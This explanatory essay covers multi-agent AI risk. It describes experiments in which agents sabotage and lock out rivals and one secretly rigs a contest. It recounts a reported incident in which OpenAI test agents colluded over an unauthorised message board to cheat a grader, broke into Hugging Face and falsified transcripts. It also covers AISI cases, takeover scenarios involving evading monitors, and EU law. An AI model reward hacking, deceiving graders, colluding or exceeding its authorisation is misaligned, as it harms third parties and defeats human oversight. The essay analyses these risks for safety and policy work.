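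Anthropic ran a similar test with groups of four agents choosing between two options, 400 times for each model. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, even though one agent with all the facts was almost always right. Tossing a coin would have been right half the time. Anthropic concludes that performance improves with a model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its individual accuracy reliably predicted how well its groups did. Both can be right if the ability appears only in the strongest models, but one result from one model doesn't establish that. A simple set of rules for sharing information considerably improved the groups in Li's study.

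Agents that listened more readily to a lone dissenter would do better on these tasks, but they might also be easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent four sources with partly overlapping information. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might be unreliable. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models were generally better at noticing the contradictions. Telling a model to be more trusting or more sceptical would improve its results on one of these tests and worsen them on the other. Agents do not yet have an equivalent of the reputations, courts and peer review that help people judge whom to believe.

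### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based its conflict experiment on something it had seen in real use. It gave three instances of the same model access to a shared machine and told each to translate the same program into a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and watched each run for four hours.

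With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They used increasingly aggressive methods to stop each other's programs, lock each other out and disguise their own work. Anthropic had given them goals that could not all be achieved, but had not told them to attack anyone. The agents kept pursuing those goals when a reasonable colleague would have asked what was going on.

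Some conflicts ended when one agent shut out the others or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents agreed on a truce, and many apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to decide. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or had not ended after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

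That is a large improvement, but greater ability did not reliably make the agents more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked out their competitors before negotiating, and could do so faster than weaker models. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. One agent, whose language was Rust, looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and took care to hide this. The agents that lost then gave up the tasks their users had set. This kind of truce ends the sabotage, but two of the three users don't get what they asked for, and nobody has consulted them.

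### Ethics in a team

The agents in the conflict experiment had different goals. Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents even though the team members shared a goal. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents worked at a consultancy and had to write a business plan. Shen and colleagues based each of these tasks on a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company, for example over discriminatory lending.

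Part of the explanation is that a team can work around a refusal. When some agents declined to contribute to a harmful plan, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Suppose each agent would refuse a request 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A single agent would then go ahead 40 per cent of the time, but in a team of five the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. Five copies that always made the same choice would go ahead only 40 per cent of the time, so in this case a team of more similar agents would be safer.

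However, refusals account for only about a fifth of the difference. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Another AI did this scoring, so they also asked people to rate 74 plans without telling them whether a single agent or a team had produced each one. The raters, who were members of the public and not ethicists, gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

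Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some without, but changing the team's structure made little difference to the gap between teams and single agents. Switching to Opus 4.5 helped more. In the consultancy, the gap on the ethics score (here between 0 and 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05. It also nearly vanished in a hospital task, where agents had to balance the cost of treatment against missed cases of sepsis. In the news recommendation task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap did not change. A developer who looked only at the team's score in that task would see progress, even though whatever made the team worse than its members remained.

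### Moltbook

Researchers built the settings for all these experiments. Moltbook, by contrast, is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and works much like the discussion site Reddit. People configure the agents but are supposed to leave the posting, commenting and voting to them. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and publishing manifestos against humanity.

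*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 185,000 active agents on Moltbook over eight months. Many overall patterns resemble those of human sites. For example, a few posts get most of the attention, and a ten-hour-old post attracts new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. But upvotes rise more slowly with comments than they do on Reddit. A post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. Discussions also grow wider without getting deeper, because most agents reply to the original post rather than to each other.

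Such patterns can't show who decided what to write. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent acted on its own. De Marzo and colleagues also excluded a small number of posts because they were flooded with spam. Those posts held about half of the comments the researchers had stored.

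In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to distinguish human from automated activity by the timing of posts. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent should post fairly regularly unless a person keeps prompting it. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the agents that posted often enough to classify seemed autonomous, 54.8 per cent seemed to be under human influence, and the rest were unclear. Evidence from a 44-hour outage supported the method. Owners had to log their agents in again when the site returned, and 88 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular posting patterns, compared with 37 per cent overall.

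Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote a given post, but it is a good reason to distrust the most dramatic stories. Li traced six of the most widespread themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. At one point, four accounts produced about a third of all comments.

Researchers disagree about the rest of the activity. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents and found that they responded to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents barely adapted to one another and that no lasting leaders emerged. An agent can copy a forum's style without forming any relationship with its members, which would explain much of the disagreement. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the exchanges only superficially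 imitate human social life. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that groups of agents develop goals of their own, though it shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether agents or people are responsible for a group's actions.

### One developer's models, for a few hours

Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models, usually many copies of one at a time, and lasted hours at most. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different developers. That variety would make failures like the flooded queue less likely, but it could make coordination harder. Some of the same problems appear elsewhere. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports frequent collusion and conformity in its simulations, and finds that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them.

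A longer study had more favourable results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 research agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude, worked for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories and reviewed each other's papers. About a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected something they had claimed before publishing their papers, although nobody required them to admit mistakes. These agents could check a claim by running the code, which an agent in a pricing game or an argument over an evacuation route can't do. People also chose the agents' topics and budgets, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents still needed human guidance.

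None of these studies tested for a hidden goal that lasts from task to task, like Sable's. In the conflict experiment, the goals came from the instructions, and removing any two agents would have ended the fight. In the job queue, no agent had a harmful goal, and removing one agent would have changed almost nothing.

The groups were also far from overpowering anyone. Their members behaved similarly much more readily than they coordinated, and the older models could barely merge their own code. Mythos 5 is better at reaching agreements and combining what its copies know, which makes it more useful for collaborative work but would also make a group of misaligned copies more dangerous.

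Most of these failures could occur even if the agents were aligned when they worked alone, but they required situations that a test of one agent would leave out, such as working with an agent that had cheated successfully or competing with another agent for the same machine. Researchers could read every message and stop the run at any time, but each user in the conflict experiment saw only one agent's task. The person best placed to step in would therefore have been whoever ran the shared machine, unless the agents had already locked that person out.

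## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of the company's source code.

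The incident is the best real test so far of the two families of threat model, because it involved both many copies of one AI model and a group that did things its members could not have done alone. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the week from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

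### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent is told about a flaw in a piece of software and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. In some tasks, the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. The test's developers did not intend this, but estimate it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

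None of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some of which could run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

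The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted those flags for full marks. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. The agents spent days trying to deceive such a grader, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

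The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about this grader. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, so most had both motives. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. Both groups agree that the agents were trying to cheat, and neither found evidence that the agents wanted Hugging Face's data for any purpose beyond the test.

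### How the agents organised themselves

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help on a service that all the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Other agents had started a separate, less used message board about five hours earlier, so the idea did not depend on one unusual agent.

The next morning, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The new agent then assigned jobs to hundreds of agents, and many passed on parts of the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

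This agent was the most important coordinator, but it did not direct all the work. The founder had suggested looking for a way into Hugging Face, and another agent took up the search and found a method that worked on 11 July. The share of active agents involved in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Different agents took charge, and the coordinator of the earlier work disengaged after finding nothing at Hugging Face that would help with its own task.

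The agents divided the attack into what they called lanes. They also developed rules for shared equipment that let an agent own a job, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. Once, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, so a second agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for signing, though one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

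Coordination also often failed. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none answered. OpenAI concludes that the swarm was not a perfectly coherent intelligence, which seems right. It looked more like an organisation whose members mostly shared a goal but worked in a hurry.

### Agents that took risks for the group

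The agents could learn some things only if one of them ruined its own chance of passing. Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen their flag and expected the imagined grader to disqualify them. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent, telling it that it had nothing to lose and that its experiment would "save hundreds", and the agent eventually appeared to go through with it. Another agent tried a risky procedure at a peer's request and never reported back, and the others then warned against repeating it.

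Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing and could give it up to raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The other agents would gain three expected passes in total, and the agent would lose 0.02. An agent concerned only with its own score would still refuse. The agents that accepted either gave weight to the success of others or treated messages from other agents as instructions, and the transcripts contain evidence for both explanations.

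This had limits. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared to run it, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and possibly unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another stopped because the attack was unauthorised, then resumed when a peer posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues describe a single agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part at all. OpenAI quotes others that withdrew and says some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

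Agents could also restrain one another. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first complied. But no agent alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and some of them saw no way to do so.

### How reliable are the transcripts?

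The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents under study had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the grader. The falsifications that the investigators found were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

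OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this conflict affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport raises a more basic objection. He points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and that models imitate the science fiction in their training data. He considers it close to research malpractice to present selected excerpts as evidence of a scheming collective. In his view, the companies connected an unpredictable kind of program to powerful tools and left it unsupervised.

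One of Newport's readers replied that attributing goals to the agents is useful if it helps predict what they do. It is hard to explain why agents that already had correct flags kept working for days unless they held the belief about a stricter grader. The messages, assignments and intrusions can also be counted without taking the agents' reasoning at face value. Newport's warning applies most strongly to the dramatic remarks about sacrifice and the collective.

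He also corrected his essay's description of the swarm, which he had first called an ordinary orchestrator with subagents. On 1 September he added that OpenAI had run many hundreds of largely independent agents. The distinction is important because nobody had designed these agents to be a team.

### What OpenAI thinks went wrong in training

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misalignment. The first is reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating had increased during training.

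The second is persistence. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the message board. Customers want persistence in most jobs, but on an impossible task, a persistent agent tries everything that is permitted and then tries things that are not.

The third is unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes the models generalised from this that collaboration is helpful even when the tool is switched off. In May, an agent in training left a note asking whether anyone else had a file it lacked, and other agents found the note. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

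OpenAI adds that the research model was in training while that earlier message board existed. The agents therefore had a precedent for the board of 8 July, and some of the behaviour had already earned rewards.

In the last pattern, agents adopted goals from one another. They had learned to act on other agents' requests, but not to ask whether those agents had any authority. This explains the six-minute deadline better than a secret plan would. It also complicates the idea that the group developed a will of its own, since each agent's willingness to follow others came partly from its training.

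### What people did and did not do

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. The agents lacked the usual safety filters, the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and the second AI that reviews risky actions. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they were not running on this test. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

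In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would do so would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the safeguards also made each agent 100 times less likely to start one, the chance that any of them did would fall to about 3 per cent. A small trial could easily miss the problem, since a test of 100 agents without the safeguards would reveal it only about 1 per cent of the time.

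People also missed several opportunities to intervene:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of that service made it crash. The security team repaired and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

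The leaders handling the July response did not understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered, though others in the company had seen the communication weeks before. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the same kind of agents on the same impossible tasks, and a new board appeared the next day.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, other agents had gained full control of a research cluster in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, connected the two events the following day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It has since paused some training and now expects staff to halt an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

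According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. OpenAI still considers the incident the most severe activity of its kind it has found from its models.

### One model's flaw, repeated many times?

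The simplest interpretation is that hundreds of copies of one badly trained model made the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the incident a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Nearly all the attackers ran on one model, faced the same kind of obstacle and were working toward the same result. Training the model to report an impossible task and stop would probably have prevented the incident.

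This explains why so many agents were willing to cheat, but it explains less of what they achieved. Anthropic's agents had flooded a job queue without communicating, because they were alike. In this incident, most of the agents turned to Hugging Face within hours of one agent's success. If similarity alone had led them there, they would have done so at scattered times, as each thought of it. Wijk and colleagues also believe that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

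Anderson treats the incident as a correlated failure, which he thinks can happen in two ways. Bad behaviour can spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment can affect many agents at once. Both seem to have happened in July. Impossible tasks led many agents to look for ways to cheat, and messages then directed them towards the same target.

Anderson adds a caution about the first of these. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the messages may have influenced agents that needed little persuading. Nobody can tell from the records how a well-behaved agent would have reacted, because few saw the board.

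A British case suggests that the problem extends beyond one model. On 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected suspicious traffic while testing seven models on a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

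In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. An agent also publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real. With so few runs, the difference between the two models is only suggestive. Still, models from two developers cheated on hard tasks and sought help from agents they were not supposed to work with, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's research model cannot fully explain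 the behavior, though training methods common to both developers could.

### Could a swarm take over a company?

Alex Mallen and Girish Gupta published an analysis on 23 July, before most of the details were known. They thought the model was probably a score-seeker, an AI that tries to get a high score on its current task whatever the instructions or consequences. Such an AI has no long-term plan and does not much care whether people catch it afterwards. They considered a score-seeker less dangerous than an AI like Sable.

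Mallen and Gupta still worried that a score-seeker used for safety research might produce work that only looks successful, and that a much more capable one might find that the surest way to get a high score is to take control away from the people who award it. They also did not know whether a copy of the model would report its peers if it were used as a monitor. The investigation gives some reason to doubt that it would, because many agents helped others to their own disadvantage and almost none considered reporting them.

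In a personal essay not written on behalf of METR, Cotra describes a more direct route to disaster. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps supplying computing power and training better models, which the agents recruit. As staff hand over more work, the agents gain control of the company and the next generation of AI. Governments and armed forces depend on that AI by then, so the agents can take power from them too. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, Cotra considers the July incident more than halfway to a takeover, and she thinks agents could be capable of the first step within another six months.

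Parts of this sequence have already happened on a small scale. The agents gained control of systems inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access, which resembles recruiting a newer model. OpenAI kept supplying the computing power because it did not know what was happening.

The agents showed no sign of wanting to remain in place after the test. They tried to deceive automated checks but only rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same time, probably because of some outside process, and the attack quickly lost momentum. Cotra answers that the agents could easily have aimed their efforts at human investigators if they had had a reason to. That is plausible, and the reason they lacked was a goal that outlasts the task.

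Anderson suggests where such a goal might come from, loosely following a post by Oak Hu and Mallen about the indirect takeover risk from swarms. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help than one with a modest goal, so it has more reason to recruit others. If agents in a swarm sometimes acquire new goals, the ambitious goals may spread furthest. When people shut swarms down, the most persistent and best hidden swarms are most likely to survive.

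Anderson calls the evidence from July mixed. The first board disappeared and another replaced it, which fits the last step of his argument. The agents did look for help mainly when they were stuck, but their goal stayed modest. A few days is also too short to show much about selection. His practical advice does not depend on this argument. He recommends that the AI monitoring a group be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different model family.

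### The argument about single-agent thinking

One critic, writing on an AI safety forum after the attack, blamed a fixation on single agents. Researchers had warned about unwanted coordination for years, and Hammond and colleagues had described it in detail in 2025, but OpenAI failed to watch for it even after seeing it happen. The critic complained that much of the discussion afterwards was still about whether one misaligned model could take over the world, and traced this habit to Bostrom's doubts about multipolar worlds. As a result, the critic argued, developers neglect fairly easy precautions, such as testing whole groups of agents, monitoring for collusion and giving agents a way to report misconduct.

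The events before the attack support part of this criticism. OpenAI's staff treated the crash of 4 July as a security fault in one service, even though supposedly separate agents were talking to each other, which was stranger. A reporting channel for the agents would also have taken little to set up. Some agents considered telling someone but could not see how. Most never thought of it, so a channel alone might have achieved little.

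However, the most obvious missing safeguard was ordinary monitoring of individual agents' reasoning. According to OpenAI, this would have caught the attack because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Better theories about groups of agents were not needed to catch this attack, but they may be needed in future if agents split up a harmful task, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

Analyzing single agents is still useful. Three of OpenAI's four patterns could have appeared, at least in some form, in an agent working alone, and the fourth depends on how each agent responds to requests. The critic has a stronger case about tests. OpenAI would not have seen a coordinator inherit another agent's notes and assign work to hundreds of others by studying one agent on one impossible task, however carefully.

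### Why collusion was so easy

Drexler had argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile when designers make the systems different and give some of them reasons to expose others. OpenAI's test met almost none of his conditions.

The agents were very similar, and their goals did not conflict. One agent's passing did not hurt the others, so an agent lost nothing by sharing a way to cheat. The agents ran for long periods, and the board served as a shared memory that outlasted any single agent. Through the board, they also learned things they were not supposed to know.

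Most importantly, a single defector could not ruin the scheme. Some agents walked away, but the rest carried on. Drexler's design would have included critics assigned to find cheating, and an honest critic that could reach OpenAI's staff could have ended the attack. Without one, safety depended entirely on keeping the agents apart. The incident therefore doesn't refute Drexler's argument, but it shows that agents can carry out an attack together when a developer relies on separation and the separation fails.

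Making agents compete for marks might have discouraged them from sharing, but Anderson warns that training agents against each other can teach them to exploit or sabotage their rivals.

### The five questions

Each agent had its own goal of passing the test, which came from how OpenAI had trained and instructed the model. Removing any one agent would have changed little, because a second board already existed and several agents shared the coordination. Withdrawing the research model would have removed about 95 per cent of the attackers, but it might not have prevented every attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

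Capability was spread across the group of agents. Individual agents made the decisive discoveries, but they built on work that others had shared. Together they could break into a well-known technology company, but they were very far from being able to overpower all opposition. They depended entirely on OpenAI for their computing power and stopped when their runs ended.

The agents acted only loosely as a single AI. They shared an aim, assigned work and sometimes gave up their own chances for the group, which takes much more coordination than identical copies making identical mistakes. They also quarrelled, ignored instructions and dropped projects that no longer helped them. Yudkowsky and Soares would count them as a single AI only if their rivalry was not serious, and it was not serious for most of that week.

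The harm required misaligned AI, in the ordinary sense that the agents knowingly did what their instructions ruled out, but it did not require a hidden long-term goal or hostility to people. The incident falls between the two families of threat models because the flaw was in the model, while the scale of the damage came from the group of agents and the company's decisions.

OpenAI was best placed to notice and stop the incident. It could see every agent's reasoning and switch all of them off, and some of its staff had recognised a message board as early as May. Hugging Face could see only strange activity on its own servers, but it locked the agents out before OpenAI knew they had been there.

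## The EU AI Act and other rules: what the law treats as the source of risk

Lawyers are now arguing over whether European law covers the attack on Hugging Face. The answer depends largely on what legislators took to be the source of danger. Regulators cannot watch everything, so legislators must choose whether a rule applies to an AI model, the company that develops it, a system that another company puts to use, or a whole network of systems. Each choice implies a threat model. For example, requiring tests of every model before sale makes sense if testers can recognise a dangerous model by examining it alone.

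### What "systemic risk" means in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term refers to the wide effects of a single model, not to many AI systems acting on one another. The Act's definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*) limit it to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread from the developer to the firms that build on the model and their customers.

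A model that could teach thousands of people to make a pathogen fits this definition well, but a market crash caused by thousands of agents might not, if none of them runs on a model near the frontier.

The Act uses computing power as a first test. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, another online copy, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would be just over the line:

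6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

Ten specialist models that each took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train would all fall below the threshold, although their combined total is twice the threshold. The number of copies a developer runs doesn't affect the calculation. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and its criteria include the model's autonomy, tools and number of users. These criteria let it partly consider how people use a model, but it still has to designate one model at a time.

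*Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the developer of a model in this category to evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer must also protect the model and the machines it runs on from intruders.

The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does include misuse that results from an AI system's interaction with other AI systems. But the Act uses this term mainly in its rules for high-risk products, such as medical devices, and not in its rules for general-purpose models.

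### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Most large developers follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with these duties. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that the code singles out, including loss of control and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes among the possible causes. Apart from the legal wording, this closely resembles Bostrom's threat model.

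The code does mention groups of agents, in an appendix on sources of risk. Developers have to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems, come into conflict with them, or fail to coordinate with them. But the code treats these as tendencies of a model and largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer, so a developer could test one model with a few simulated partners and never run a thousand copies together.

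Other passages could support a broader test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models rather than whole AI systems, but developers who sign it accept that they should take into account the software around a model and the computing power available while it runs, as far as they can foresee them. For example, a developer who sells a product in which forty copies of a model share a workspace can foresee that workspace.

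Signatories also agree to run lighter tests during development and to review their safety framework after near misses that suggest an unacceptable risk. OpenAI has signed the code. In May, six weeks before the attack, its staff saw agents using a forbidden message board. A regulator could plausibly call that a near miss.

### The Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had outlined. Rules on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may lead to fines followed on 10 August. These rules, reproduced in the Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover the appointment of independent experts and the technical means by which developers must open their models to inspection.

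The Commission used the first of these powers within weeks. By the end of August it had sent questions to more than 30 AI developers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The questions concern security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

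Formal proceedings could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying on 4 December that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Google might face similar questions. Joana Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a Gemini model also entered three companies' systems during a test, after guessing credentials that it treated as authorised.

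### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, because the Act's duties begin when someone places a product on the market.

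Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the law ignores whatever they keep in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already worked through four readings under which the Act would cover internal use, along with the objections to them. Several parts of the text help this side:

- Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from the development of a model as well as from its sale and use.
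- One of the Act's explanatory recitals exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- The exemption for research does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate attempt to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had not meant its agents to leave their test environment. The recital is more useful against a company whose unreleased AI writes the code for its products than against one running a hacking test.

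The Commission has an easier case against OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part. It could argue that a developer has to manage the risks of a model it has put on the market everywhere, including in its own tests. But Sol accounted for only about a twentieth of the attackers, so an inquiry limited to Sol would leave out most of what happened.

Tying legal duties to the market makes sense if the danger reaches the public through customers, but it works badly for a model that can do harm during a test, and for AI that a company uses mainly to build better AI. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

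The Act's reporting rules have a similar gap. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

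After OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, the company filed a report with the EU, though nobody had stolen anything or shown any measurable harm. The code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that neither deadline obviously applies when a model merely does something nobody intended. Early cases of agents organising are likely to fall into this gap.

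### American rules on developers

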